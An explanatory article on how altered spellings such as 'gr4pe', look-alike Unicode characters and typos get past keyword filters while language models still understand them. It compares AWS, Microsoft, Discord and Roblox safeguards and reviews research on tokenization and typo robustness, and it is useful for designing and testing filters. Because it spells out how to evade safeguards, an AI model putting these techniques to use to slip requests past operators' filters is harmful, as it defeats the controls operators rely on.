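# Altered spellings as a test of keyword filters and language-model safeguards

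## What are keyword filters and model-based safeguards?

Companies that run chatbots usually restrict what people can ask and what the chatbot can answer. The older method is a keyword filter, a program that blocks text containing a listed word, phrase, pattern or combination of words. Many services now add model-based safeguards, which use a model trained on examples to decide which text to allow. People outside the company often can't tell which of these stopped their message, because both may produce the same apology. One way to find out is the spelling test, in which a person sends the same request twice, once spelled normally and once with a word altered but still recognisable, and compares the responses. A keyword filter can miss the altered word because it compares letters, while a model trained on a large amount of text often recognises it anyway.

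### The path of a message

Suppose an orange-juice company runs a chatbot for its customers and doesn't want it to discuss grapes. A customer types "Which grape makes the sweetest juice?" An input filter checks the question before the chatbot receives it. If "grape" is on the filter's list of blocked words, the filter stops the message and the customer sees a prewritten reply, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." If the question gets through, the language model behind the chatbot (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) writes an answer, and an output filter checks it before the customer sees it. A customer who asks about "the fruit that wine comes from" gets past the input filter because the question contains no listed word, but the output filter can still block the answer, which will probably contain "grape".

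Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out language models through Amazon Bedrock, sells this arrangement ready-made. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the input against all of the operator's rules in parallel to save time. If the input breaks a rule, the service returns a preset message and discards the model's work. If the answer breaks a rule, the service replaces it with a preset message or masks the sensitive part. The set-up steps in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* include a checkbox for using the same message in both cases. If it's ticked, the juice company's customer can't tell from the wording whether the question or the answer set off the filter.

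### How a keyword filter matches text

The strictest rule is exact matching, which counts a whole word in the message only if it is identical to an entry on the list. AWS's word filter uses this rule. An operator can enter up to 10,000 items, each up to three words long, and apply each one to inputs, outputs or both. AWS also supplies a profanity list that it keeps updating.

Substring matching finds the listed letters anywhere, including inside longer words. A substring filter for "grape" also blocks "grapevine" and "grapefruit", which is a problem if the juice company sells grapefruit juice. Some products let the operator choose the type of matching. One of them, described in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, matches whole words only and ignores capitalization by default, but the operator can change both settings. It can also replace the listed word with a placeholder and let the rest of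 the message through.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In the pattern `\bgrapes?\b`, each `\b` marks the edge of a word and `s?` makes the "s" optional, so the pattern matches "grape" and "grapes" but not "grapefruit". The blocklists that Microsoft offers with its hosted models accept plain terms or regular expressions. AWS puts regular expressions in a separate filter for sensitive information, according to its *Create your guardrail*.

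An operator can also write a rule that blocks a message only if it contains several words, such as both "grape" and "juice". A question about the grape harvest then passes. AWS's three-word phrases are similar but narrower, since an exact match on "sweet grape juice" requires those words side by side. Combination rules block fewer innocent messages than single-word rules, but they are also harder to work out from outside. A customer whose question about grape juice is blocked may wrongly conclude that "grape" alone triggers the filter.

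Whatever the rule, the program receives text and reports whether it matches, often with the matching entry. The result does not depend on what the customer meant.

### Errors, and the town of Scunthorpe

A filter can make two kinds of errors. A false positive is harmless text that the filter blocks, such as the order for grapefruit juice. A false negative is prohibited text that the filter lets through, such as the question about the fruit that wine comes from.

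The best-known kind of false positive from keyword filters is the "Scunthorpe problem", in which a filter blocks innocent text because it contains a listed string. The name comes from an English town whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about the dangers of computer systems, reported that the online service AOL's registration program refused Doug Blackie when he entered Scunthorpe as his home town. After several discussions with AOL staff, he found that the program accepted "Sconthorpe", so he had unintentionally shown that changing one vowel could get a blocked word past the filter.

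In May 2020 Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, dominated the political news for days, yet his name never appeared among Twitter's trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern, who traced this to Twitter's anti-pornography filters and noted that misspellings trended instead, among them #cummnings, #dominiccummigs and #sackcummimgs. All three still contain "cum", so a plain substring search for that word would have stopped them too. None contains the longer string "cumming", which appears in the correct surname. A filter that blocked "cumming" would explain the whole pattern, though Twitter may have used some other rule with the same results.

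### How a trained classifier decides

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text as allowed or not allowed. Its developers collect many texts, people or other programs label each one, and training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then scores each new message, usually once for each category of harm. The operator sets a threshold, and the service blocks messages that reach it.

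AWS and Microsoft both sell classifiers alongside their word lists, but the classifiers' scores measure different things. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes AWS's score as a measure of confidence, meaning how likely the text is to be hateful, for example. One statement can be classified as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and insults with low confidence. At the lowest filter strength, AWS blocks only high-confidence cases, and at the highest it also blocks low-confidence ones. Microsoft's scores measure the severity of the content, from safe through low and medium to high. A mild insult could therefore get a high score from AWS, because it is plainly an insult, and a low one from Microsoft.

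AWS and Microsoft also use "high" in opposite ways. The "high" setting at AWS blocks the most material, while the "high" threshold at Microsoft flags only the worst. Microsoft calls the high threshold the "most restrictive" in its guardrails overview, but this appears to be a mistake, since the low threshold flags everything the high one does and more. By default, Microsoft blocks both prompts and answers at medium severity, according to its *Configure content filters*.

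Microsoft's definitions for the violence category include "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of safe text. A keyword filter with "bomb" on its list blocks that sentence, whereas a classifier can learn from its training examples that such sentences are harmless. Microsoft's example defines how the classifier should score the sentence but doesn't measure how often it does so, and classifiers make many errors. They can also misjudge altered spellings, although AWS promises better handling of typographical errors in the newer of its two versions (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025).

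### Language models as judges, and refusals

Instead of a classifier, the juice company could use a second language model as a judge. It would send this model the customer's message with an instruction such as "Reply yes if this message is about grapes." The judge replies in text, and an ordinary program uses the reply to block or pass the message. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes secondary language models, working as judges or as classifiers, as the dominant approach to checking a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In practice, the two roles overlap. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, is a family of language models that Meta trained further only to sort text into categories of harm.

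Developers can also use a judge to build a classifier. *Safe responses matter* (2026) presents OutGuard, an output filter built this way. Language models first label a set of generated answers as harmful or harmless. Small classifiers then learn to predict these labels from the numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it processes text. When the filter is in use, each classifier votes by comparing its score with a threshold, and the service releases the answer if more than half vote that it is safe.

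Developers also train language models to decline certain requests themselves, without a separate component. The model may refuse outright, give a partial answer or change the subject. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students ask a chatbot for an offensive joke about Scotsmen and warns them that the model may "self-censor" even where the content filter would not block the request.

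Classifiers, judges and trained refusals all count as model-based safeguards, because a trained model makes the decision in each. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions), instead separates rules, trained models and large language models. It also sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after the model writes its answer. Keyword detectors can also be used on finished answers, and the survey describes them as the most elementary way of checking those.

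### What the user sees when several safeguards run at once

A service can run all of these together. Microsoft lets an operator submit a message once and get back both the blocklist entries it matched and the classifier's severity rating for each category. The operator can also have the analysis stop at the first blocklist match, before the classifier runs. If the juice company chooses that setting, the list blocks a question containing the correctly spelled "grape", and nobody learns how the classifier would have scored it. A question with "grape" misspelled doesn't match the list, so it goes on to the classifier. If the classifier blocks it, the customer sees the same refusal for both spellings, even though different safeguards blocked them.

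Researchers who control the whole system can tell whether the filter or the chatbot caused a refusal. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter named Jev, which gives each prompt a harmfulness score. Jev immediately rejects prompts that score above an upper threshold, and for those in a middle range it also checks the chatbot's answer. It blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 24 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection that includes innocent questions that sound dangerous. The chatbot itself refused three more of the harmless prompts. A user would have seen 27 refusals of harmless prompts without being able to tell that the filter caused 24 of them.

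The researchers used a keyword detector to identify refusals among the chatbot's answers. In the baseline results, it counted three refusals of harmless prompts, but one was actually a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

### Cost, speed and predictability

Word lists remain attractive partly because they cost very little. In AWS's European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, word filters and regular expressions are free, while classifier filters cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. Checking a million short customer messages with a classifier would cost about €260, plus a similar sum for the answers if they are equally short. That is not much for a large company, and it used to be more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut for these filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 units,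 which implies an earlier price of $0.75. A judge adds the cost of running another language model. A trained refusal needs no separate check, but the operator still pays to run the chatbot's model. An input filter can save that money, since AWS doesn't charge for the chatbot's model when the filter blocks the prompt.

Word lists are also faster than models. An ordinary computer can look up a short message in a list of 10,000 words in well under a millisecond. *Reflex-Guard* sets the limit for real-time services at 100 milliseconds and finds language-model judges too slow for it, with cloud services adding 100 to 300 milliseconds of network delay. The paper promotes a faster method of its own, so it may overstate how slow the alternatives are. A word list hosted in the cloud would also have the same network delay.

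Until someone edits it, a keyword filter gives the same result for the same text, and anyone with the list and the matching rule can work out that result in advance. At Microsoft, edits usually take effect within five minutes, so two tests on the same day may use different lists. Nobody can be sure how a classifier will score a new sentence without running it, and the model may change without the operator doing anything. AWS updates its underlying models automatically and recommends that customers keep testing their safeguards for this reason. Trained refusals vary even more, because chatbots commonly pick their words with some randomness and may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

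Lists are also much easier to inspect. If the juice company's filter blocks an innocent message, an employee can find and delete the entry responsible. A classifier returns a category and a number without identifying the word responsible. Microsoft suggests that operators try other thresholds and contact its support staff if false positives persist. This may be why Microsoft recommends combining the two methods. It considers its classifiers sufficient for most purposes and offers blocklists for terms that matter to one business.

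Operators get far more information about why a message was blocked than their users do. Kong makes software that sits between applications and the models they call, and its *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a verbose mode that returns the reason for a block, for example that a message reached level 2 in the violence category. The operator decides whether to turn that mode on and whether users see the result.

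## Why does a changed spelling get past a keyword filter?

A computer stores each character of a text as a number. In the usual code "g" is 103, "r" is 114, "a" is 97, "p" is 112 and "e" is 101, so the entry "grape" on the juice company's list is stored as 103, 114, 97, 112, 101. Suppose a customer types "Which gr4pe makes the sweetest juice?" A filter that uses exact matching splits the question into words and compares each one with the entry. "Which" differs at the first character. "gr4pe" differs at the third, because the digit 4 is stored as 52 and "a" as 97. The other four characters are the same, but an exact match requires all five, so the filter reports no match for "gr4pe", just as it did for "Which", and the question goes through to the chatbot.

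Capital letters have their own character codes ("G" is 71), so "grape" can be written 32 ways by changing only the capitalization. Filters usually convert everything to lower case before checking it.

### Twelve ways to write "grape"

If customers typing "grape" can write the "g" as "g" or "9", the "a" as "a", "4" or "@", and the "e" as "e" or "3", there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible spellings. Six begin with "g": grape, grap3, gr4pe, gr4p3, gr@pe and gr@p3. The other six replace the "g" with "9". An exact match on "grape" misses 11 of the 12.

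The company could list all 12, or write the regular expression `[g9]r[a4@]p[e3]`, in which each pair of brackets matches any one of the characters inside it. This works when there are few substitutes, but there are often many. In American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), Brian Hayes describes a calculation by Rob Cockerham, who counted the characters that could stand in for each letter of the drug's name. Cockerham got 3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings, six times as many entries as AWS's word filter accepts. Allowing stray characters between the letters raised his count to about 6 × 10²⁰. Most of those are unreadable, but Hayes thought at least a million were readable.

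Spammers used far fewer spellings. Hayes found 113 spellings of the name in about 10,000 spam messages he had received. A filter's list can easily hold 113 entries, but its operator learns each spelling only after somebody has used it.

### Normalisation

The company can instead normalise each message, which means converting it to a standard form before matching. The program changes every "9" to "g", every "4" or "@" to "a" and every "3" to "e", and then looks for "grape". All 12 spellings become "grape", so one entry is enough. The program should do this on a copy of the message, because the same changes would turn an order for "3 bottles" into "e bottles".

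Some digits can stand for more than one letter. The "1" in "ju1ce" is an "i", but the "1" in "p1um" is an "l", so a filter has to try both letters to catch both words. Converting digits to letters can also produce words that nobody wrote. If the company lists "ale" and the filter reads "4" as "a", "1" as "l" and "3" as "e", then "Where is order 413?" becomes "Where is order ale?" and is blocked. Shortening repeated letters to catch "graaape" causes a similar problem, because "beet" and "bet" become the same word.

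None of this helps with "grpe" or "garpe", because normalisation only replaces characters where they stand. "Grpe" has no character to turn into the missing "a", and "garpe" has the right letters but two are in the wrong order.

### Edit distance

A filter can catch altered spellings by measuring how far each word in the message is from each word on its list. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other. In Levenshtein distance, the best-known version, a change means inserting, deleting or replacing a letter. The spelling "grpe" is one change from "grape", so a filter that allows one change catches it.

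A filter that blocks every word one change away from "grape" also blocks "grade", "graph" and "grave". It would block a message from a customer who asks what grade of oranges the company buys, and one from a customer who signs her name "Grace".

Swapped letters are harder to catch with Levenshtein distance, which counts "garpe" as two changes from "grape" because both swapped letters have to be replaced. Damerau–Levenshtein distance, a variant, counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one change. An operator who uses the ordinary version and raises the limit to two will catch "garpe" but also block "trade", "grain" and "shape", so a customer can no longer ask about the shape of the bottle. Short words cause false matches even with a limit of one. If "fig" is on the list, the filter will also block "big", "fit" and "fix".

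In *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, Sood, Antin and Churchill tried edit distance on comments that users of a social news site had posted in 2010. Paid workers marked which comments contained profanity, disguised or not. They agreed well enough on 6,354 comments, and 9.4% of those were profane. In a pilot run, the program flagged "shirt" and the names "Mike" and "Ash". The researchers then had it skip any word in an English dictionary or a list of first names, and varied the number of permitted changes with word length.

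The same dictionary check would keep the filter from blocking "grade", "graph", "grave" and "Grace". It would also let "gape juice" through, because "gape" is a word. If a customer left the "h" off "graph", the filter would still block the result, because "grap" is in no dictionary and is one letter short of "grape".

Adding edit distance raised the share of profane comments caught by the better of two word lists only from 37% to 42%, or about 30 more comments. Precision, the share of flagged comments that were profane, barely changed (56% before and 55% after). Most of what the list missed was probably slang that wasn't on it, or words too heavily disguised for the edit-distance limit.

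### Spaces, look-alikes and sound-alikes

If a customer types "g r a p e", the program splits it into five one-letter words, none of them close to the entry "grape". The program can delete all spaces before searching, but then it also matches words formed across the gaps, which is another case of the Scunthorpe problem. For example, "If I go" becomes "ifigo", which contains "fig".

Look-alike characters are harder to spot because they leave the word looking normal. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, gives the Latin "a" the number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" the number 1072, but most fonts draw them identically. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, gives the example of "paypal" with Cyrillic a's. It also publishes a table that maps look-alikes to a single representative character. The table covers 6,565 characters, according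 to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. To compare two words, a program removes characters that normally don't display, replaces the others with their representatives and checks whether the results match.

The Consortium warns that this test can be too inclusive. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the table treats the first and third as alike even if a reader could tell them apart. The table also turns every digit 1 into "l", so "ju1ce" becomes "julce" and still doesn't match "juice". Because the table is for characters that people confuse by eye, a filter needs a separate rule to read "4" as "a".

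Sound-alikes such as "grayp" change several letters at once. The Wall Street Journal reported spammers using "vyagrah". A filter can compare sounds using a method such as Soundex, which keeps a word's first letter, drops the later vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit. "Grape" and "grayp" both become G610, but so do "group", "gravy" and "grief". Chinese has many more words that sound the same, which is why users in China rely on sound-alikes so much.

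The table below compares three of these methods. Normalisation here means the four substitutions from the 12-spelling example, and the last column uses Levenshtein distance on the original text.

| Text | Exact match | Normalisation, then exact match | One change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gr4pe | no match | match | match |
| gr4p3 | no match | match | no match |
| grpe | no match | no match | match |
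| garpe | no match | no match | no match |
| g r a p e | no match | no match | no match |
| "grape" with a Cyrillic "а" | no match | no match | match |
| grayp | no match | no match | no match |
| grade (harmless) | no match | no match | match |

An operator can normalise the text first and then block any word that differs from a listed word by at most one character change. If the listed word is "grape", this filter still misses "garpe", "g r a p e" and "grayp", and it still blocks "grade".

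### "Microslop"

In March 2026, Microsoft was blocking every message that contained "Microslop", a mocking nickname for the company, in the community it runs on the chat service Discord for people interested in its AI assistant Copilot. Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026) reported that blocked messages never appeared in the channel, and only the sender saw a notice that the message contained an inappropriate phrase. Once the news reached X, people began trying other spellings. "Microsl0p", with a zero, got through at first. Jacobs, in *Microsoft blocks the word 'Microslop' in Copilot Discord*, reported that "Micr0slop" did too, and took this as a sign of plain keyword matching.

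She was almost certainly right, because Microsoft more or less confirmed it. The company told Windows Latest that spammers had been flooding the channel with large blocks of text, so it had "added temporary filters for select terms". It then locked down the server while it worked on stronger safeguards. Many users thought that Microsoft just wanted to silence the joke. We can't tell from the spellings whether the filter was meant to stop spam or mockery, since the zero would have got through either way.

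Discord offers server owners a built-in filter that would behave this way. Its keywords ignore capitals but otherwise match exactly. *Auto Moderation*, Discord's developer documentation, explains that an asterisk can make a keyword match the start of a word, the end of a word or any part of the text. The news reports don't identify the filter that Microsoft used, but if it was this one, asterisks would have helped only a little. The keyword `microsl*` catches "Microsl0p" but misses "Micr0slop". The keyword `*slop*` does the reverse and also blocks "slope". The shorter `micros*` blocks every mention of Microsoft.

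The block didn't last long. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reported that people on the server were using the word freely and that there was a suggestion to switch to "Sloppysoft". Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt* also found the word allowed again. In late September, WinFuture's *Microslop* (2026) and PCWPlus' *A Streisand-effektus* reported the word's return as news. Either Microsoft had restored the filter in between, or the two outlets reported the change about six months after it happened.

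This filter moderated messages that people wrote to each other. The episode reveals nothing about how Copilot itself would respond to either spelling.

### Roblox adds a larger model

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a chat filter that originally consisted of a set of rules and small specialised models that Roblox had trained with the help of a larger one. Roblox considers the small models very good at finding words from a list but poor at recognising terms that keep changing. Very large models reason better, but they are too slow to check every message in a live game, and their mistakes often include false positives.

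In the update Roblox announced on 5 March 2026, a very large model checks only the messages that small models classify with low confidence. Roblox reports that in its experiments the combined system was better at detecting both "leet-speak", in which digits or symbols replace letters, and more sophisticated evasions.

The announcement gives no figure for altered spellings. Its claimed 20-fold reduction in false negatives applies only to messages that share or ask for personal information, such as phone numbers. If a small model is wrongly confident that a disguised word is harmless, the message never reaches the large model. How often that happens depends on how well the small models' confidence matches their accuracy, and Roblox doesn't report this.

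### Why operators keep word lists

People still use word lists, even though a zero easily defeats them, partly because most people don't disguise their words. Even in Hayes's spam, 88,324 messages over three years, the plain spellings of the drug's name were by far the most common, although the senders had good reason to hide it. His spam filter caught nearly all the messages, however they spelled the name. The juice company's customers have much less reason to write "gr4pe". A list also suits an output filter, because a chatbot normally spells correctly unless a customer asks it not to.

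Keyword lists are well suited to blocking exact names. Suppose a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from mentioning a rival's brand. An employee adds the name to the output filter, which then blocks every answer containing that spelling. The company can show the court the entry and the date it was added. A trained classifier's training data may not have included the name, and its developers could give the court only an estimated error rate. But the company would still have to add likely misspellings and nicknames to the list by hand.

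Keyword lists are also quick to change. Roblox uses its rules to block new content within minutes of an event in the news. Discord advises moderators to add keywords during a raid, when many hostile users arrive at once, and Microsoft says it did roughly the same. Sightengine, which sells moderation software, considers keyword lists easier to set up than machine learning or human review. They are also inexpensive and easy to inspect. Discord's alerts show moderators the whole message and which filter stopped it.

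An operator can also use a list and a model together. When Sood and colleagues used a trained classifier alone, it caught 42% of the profane comments, with a precision of 84%. When they flagged a comment if the classifier, the word list or the edit-distance check marked it as profane, they caught 64%, but precision fell to 62%. Their classifier was an older and much simpler kind than companies use now, so a list would probably add less today. When they flagged a comment only if the classifier and at least one of the other two checks marked it, precision rose to 90%, but they caught only one profane comment in five.

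## Why can a language model still read the changed word?

When "Which gr4pe makes the sweetest juice?" gets past the juice company's filter, the chatbot will probably name a grape variety. Its language model converts the question into numbers and calculates which text is likely to follow, instead of comparing the word with a list. In a question about juice, "gr4pe" leads to much the same answer as "grape".

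### Tokens

Before the model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer cuts the message into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, developers commonly start with single characters and repeatedly join the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare strings stay split into several. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, and Gemma-2-9B, which has one of about 256,000.

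A misspelling turns a frequent string into a rare one, so the tokenizer usually splits it into pieces. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), for example, "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". A tokenizer might similarly keep "grape" whole and split "gr4pe" into "gr", "4" and "pe", though the actual split depends on its vocabulary.

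The model stores a long list of numbers for each token. Training adjusts these lists so that tokens with similar uses get similar numbers, which puts "grape" close to other fruits. The pieces "gr", "4" and "pe" occur in many different words, so their numbers don't link them to fruit. If the model used only these lists, it would miss "gr4pe" just as the filter did.

Tokenizers split altered text so differently from ordinary text that a program can detect it by counting characters per token. *Broken-Token* (2025) rewrote prompts in leet-speak, using a scheme that turns "grape" into "6r4p3", and compared their average count with that of the originals. The averages differed by far more than chance could explain with the tokenizers of Qwen-3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. A filter based on this average can flag a message as unusual without analyzing its subject, although one "gr4pe" in a long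 message would hardly change the result.

### How the model puts the word back together

A language model passes its tokens through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for each token using the tokens before it. After a few layers, the numbers for "pe" can also reflect "gr" and "4". The later word "juice" can't change those numbers, but the model can combine them with "juice" when it processes that word.

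Researchers call the rejoining of split words detokenization, and they can study it without misspellings. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took words that are normally one token and forced the model to process them in two to five pieces, such as "cats" as "ca" and "ts". The model's internal representation of the last piece came to resemble that of the whole word. The researchers then repeated the test with typos. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) makes the same comparison with words such as "table". It leaves out words that have no single token because it uses the intact word as the correct answer.

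Models differ greatly in how well they handle text split into unusual tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested three models on correctly spelled questions with every character as a separate token. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 90.8%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.3% to 69.8%, and OLMo-2-7B from 85.4% to 36.4%, not far above guessing.

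With a misspelling, the model also has to handle wrong or misplaced letters. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. In three Llama models, they compared the list of numbers representing the last piece of the scrambled word with the list for the original. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. Before the first layer, the score was around 0 however mild the scrambling. By the last layer, it was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were.

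### Letters, context and familiar mistakes

The surrounding words mattered little in this experiment, since scores barely changed when Wei and colleagues replaced them all with underscores. But every word they scrambled had at least ten letters, and hardly any English word other than "relationship" looks like "relatinioshp". Context should matter more for short words. In "gape juice", for example, only "juice" suggests that a letter is missing.

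Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, examined a similar problem with "form" and "from", which become identical if a model ignores the order of the inner letters. This causes little trouble, according to Sperduti, because few English words become identical this way, and those that do tend to appear in very different sentences. Sperduti trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on normal and on scrambled Wikipedia text, and scrambling did less harm than expected.

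Models also see many misspellings in training, because people make typos and write leet-speak online. A model can therefore learn that the text around "gr4pe" resembles the text around "grape". It can also learn that people write "4" for "a" and apply this to words it has never seen altered.

Some indirect evidence suggests that language models handle familiar mistakes more easily. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing mistakes, for instance by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The paper compares it with a program that ignores keyboard layout. At a typo rate of 40%, Gemma-3-4B solved 42.7% of a set of maths problems with the realistic typos and 26.0% with the others. At 70%, it solved 38.8% and 12.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest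 that similar typos appeared in the model's training data, but they didn't check. The advantage was much smaller on other tasks, such as reading comprehension (64.9% against 63.2% at the 40% rate).

A model can sometimes use a pattern that runs through the whole message. Muffett's *ChatGPT apparently worked out that somebody was typing with their hand shifted-right* describes a user whose hand was one key too far to the right. On a standard English keyboard, this turns "grape" into "hts[r", which has no letter in its original place. A filter based on edit distance would have to allow five changes to a five-letter word, so it would not help. But the same shift applies to every word, so a longer message gives the model more evidence of what went wrong. Muffett concludes from this single anecdote that developers shouldn't rely on blocklists to protect language models.

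### GPT-4 and scrambled news

In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues tested how much scrambling language models could tolerate. They used news items from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The mildest version kept the first and last letters of each word in place, and a harder one kept only the first. The hardest scrambled all the letters within each word, so that the golfer Jon Rahm became "oJn amRh".

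In one task, Cao and colleagues had models restore 418 scrambled sentences and scored each model by how much of the edit distance it removed. If a scrambled sentence is 40 changes away from the original and the model's answer is 2 changes away, the model has recovered 95%. GPT-4 scored above 95% in all three versions of the task. The other models did fairly well when each word's first and last letters stayed in place and much worse when they didn't.

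The other task was to answer 346 questions about scrambled news passages. A model can guess some answers without reading the passage, so the researchers also measured accuracy with random letters in place of the words. Suppose a model gets 90% right with the normal passage, 50% with random letters and 85% with the scrambled passage. Compared with random letters, the normal passage raises its accuracy by 40 percentage points and the scrambled one by 35, or 87.5% as much. For GPT-4, this ratio was 87.8% when every word was fully scrambled.

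GPT-4 also did well on algebra problems. When the researchers scrambled every word of the questions but left the worked examples in the prompt intact, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while the accuracy of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Cao and colleagues couldn't explain why GPT-4 was so much better. They thought it might have trained on a lot of text with errors or on tasks like repairing damaged text, or that the ability might appear in larger models. They tested only rearranged letters, so their results don't cover a "4" in place of an "a".

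### Typos and newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on four sets of questions covering reading comprehension, everyday physics, the likely continuation of a text, and school maths. They changed one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters next to each other. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% on the normal questions, 81.5% with replaced letters and 85.8% with swapped letters.

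Setting GPT-5.4's reasoning to high didn't help. It averaged 90.5% on normal text, 75.8% with wrong keys and 81.8% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues think early misreadings spread through the longer chain of reasoning. But they gave GPT-5.4 only 100 questions from each set, so the true difference between the two modes could be much smaller or larger.

The two studies measured different things, so these losses can't be compared directly with GPT-4's better results from 2023. Cao and colleagues left numbers unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues' typos could affect them. If a swap turns "48 bottles" into "84 bottles", a model that correctly answers the question as written will be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined maths problems that four smaller models had solved in their normal spelling. Swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases if they affected a number and in 33%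 if they didn't.

The 33% figure shows that typos in ordinary words also reduce accuracy, at least in models of this size. Zhao and colleagues found the same with MulTypo, which never alters numbers. At a typo rate of 70%, the Qwen models' accuracy on maths problems fell from around 40% to around 27%. Performance fell much less on tasks that only required judging whether one sentence follows from another.

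Zhu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with changes closer to those in an altered-spelling test. They gave Llama-3.3-70B maths questions with either the mistakes that scanning software makes when it confuses similar characters or the sound-alike words that speech recognition produces. The model scored 95% on unaltered questions, 93% at the higher rate of scanning mistakes and 94% at the higher rate of sound-alikes, but only 79% when one word in ten had swapped letters. With 100 questions per condition, the drops to 93% and 94% could easily be chance. Scanning mistakes and sound-alikes are not quite the same as leet-speak, but the result suggests that a look-alike character may be easier for a model to read than two swapped letters.

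The model needs the unusual tokens to work out the word. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention that Llama-3.1-8B gave to these tokens, its maths accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points. Correcting the spelling beforehand didn't reliably help. Their corrector restored the right word about two-thirds of the time, but a wrong correction can be worse than the typo because it removes any sign of an error, as when "gr4pe" becomes "grade".

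### Where comprehension starts to fail

Accuracy falls as more words change. On the maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with no typos, 76.0% with wrong keys in 5% of words, 70.6% at 10%, 46.1% at 20% and 19.1% at 30%.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) examined the shape of this decline in nine models that convert a whole sentence into one list of numbers. The researchers fitted the curve *f*(ε) = (1 − *c*) exp(−(*k*ε)^β) + *c*, in which ε is the amount of corruption, *k* sets the speed of the decline and *c* is the level at which it flattens out. If β is 1, each additional error removes the same fraction of what remains above *c*. They estimated β at 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.899 to 1.017. So these models probably lose some comprehension from the first typo, with no sudden collapse as typos accumulate. Chatbots may behave differently because they write answers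 instead.

Short words are probably harder to recover than long ones. One wrong letter changes a third of "fig" but only a twelfth of "relationship", and in a short word it more often produces another real word. Wei and colleagues excluded words with fewer than ten letters, so their scores don't measure how well the models would handle scrambled short words such as "grape".

The effect of typos also depends on the language. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 openly available models from three families, and the table below shows how much of their average score the models lost at a typo rate of 10%. A plus sign means the score rose.

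| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Typos presumably didn't make Gemma better at English, so differences of two or three points in this table mean little. The larger losses are mostly in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, although Greek is an exception. OLMo's small loss in Bengali is misleading because it scored only 20.3 before the researchers added typos, so its score had little room to fall.

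MulTypo doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type by entering the sound and choosing a character. Zhu and colleagues did test Chinese maths problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored 94% on the unaltered problems, 81% when they swapped characters and 64% when they replaced characters with their Unicode neighbours. A Unicode neighbour often has an unrelated meaning and sound, so this replacement is harsher than a typical typing mistake. It also provides little evidence about the sound-alikes that Chinese users choose on purpose.

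### Understanding a word and refusing a request

Suppose the juice company's chatbot has also learned to refuse questions about grapes. If a customer asks what "gr4pe" means, the chatbot may correctly reply that it is another spelling of "grape". It could still answer the next question about gr4pes, because recognising a word and applying a rule to it are separate skills, so a spelling test needs to check comprehension separately.

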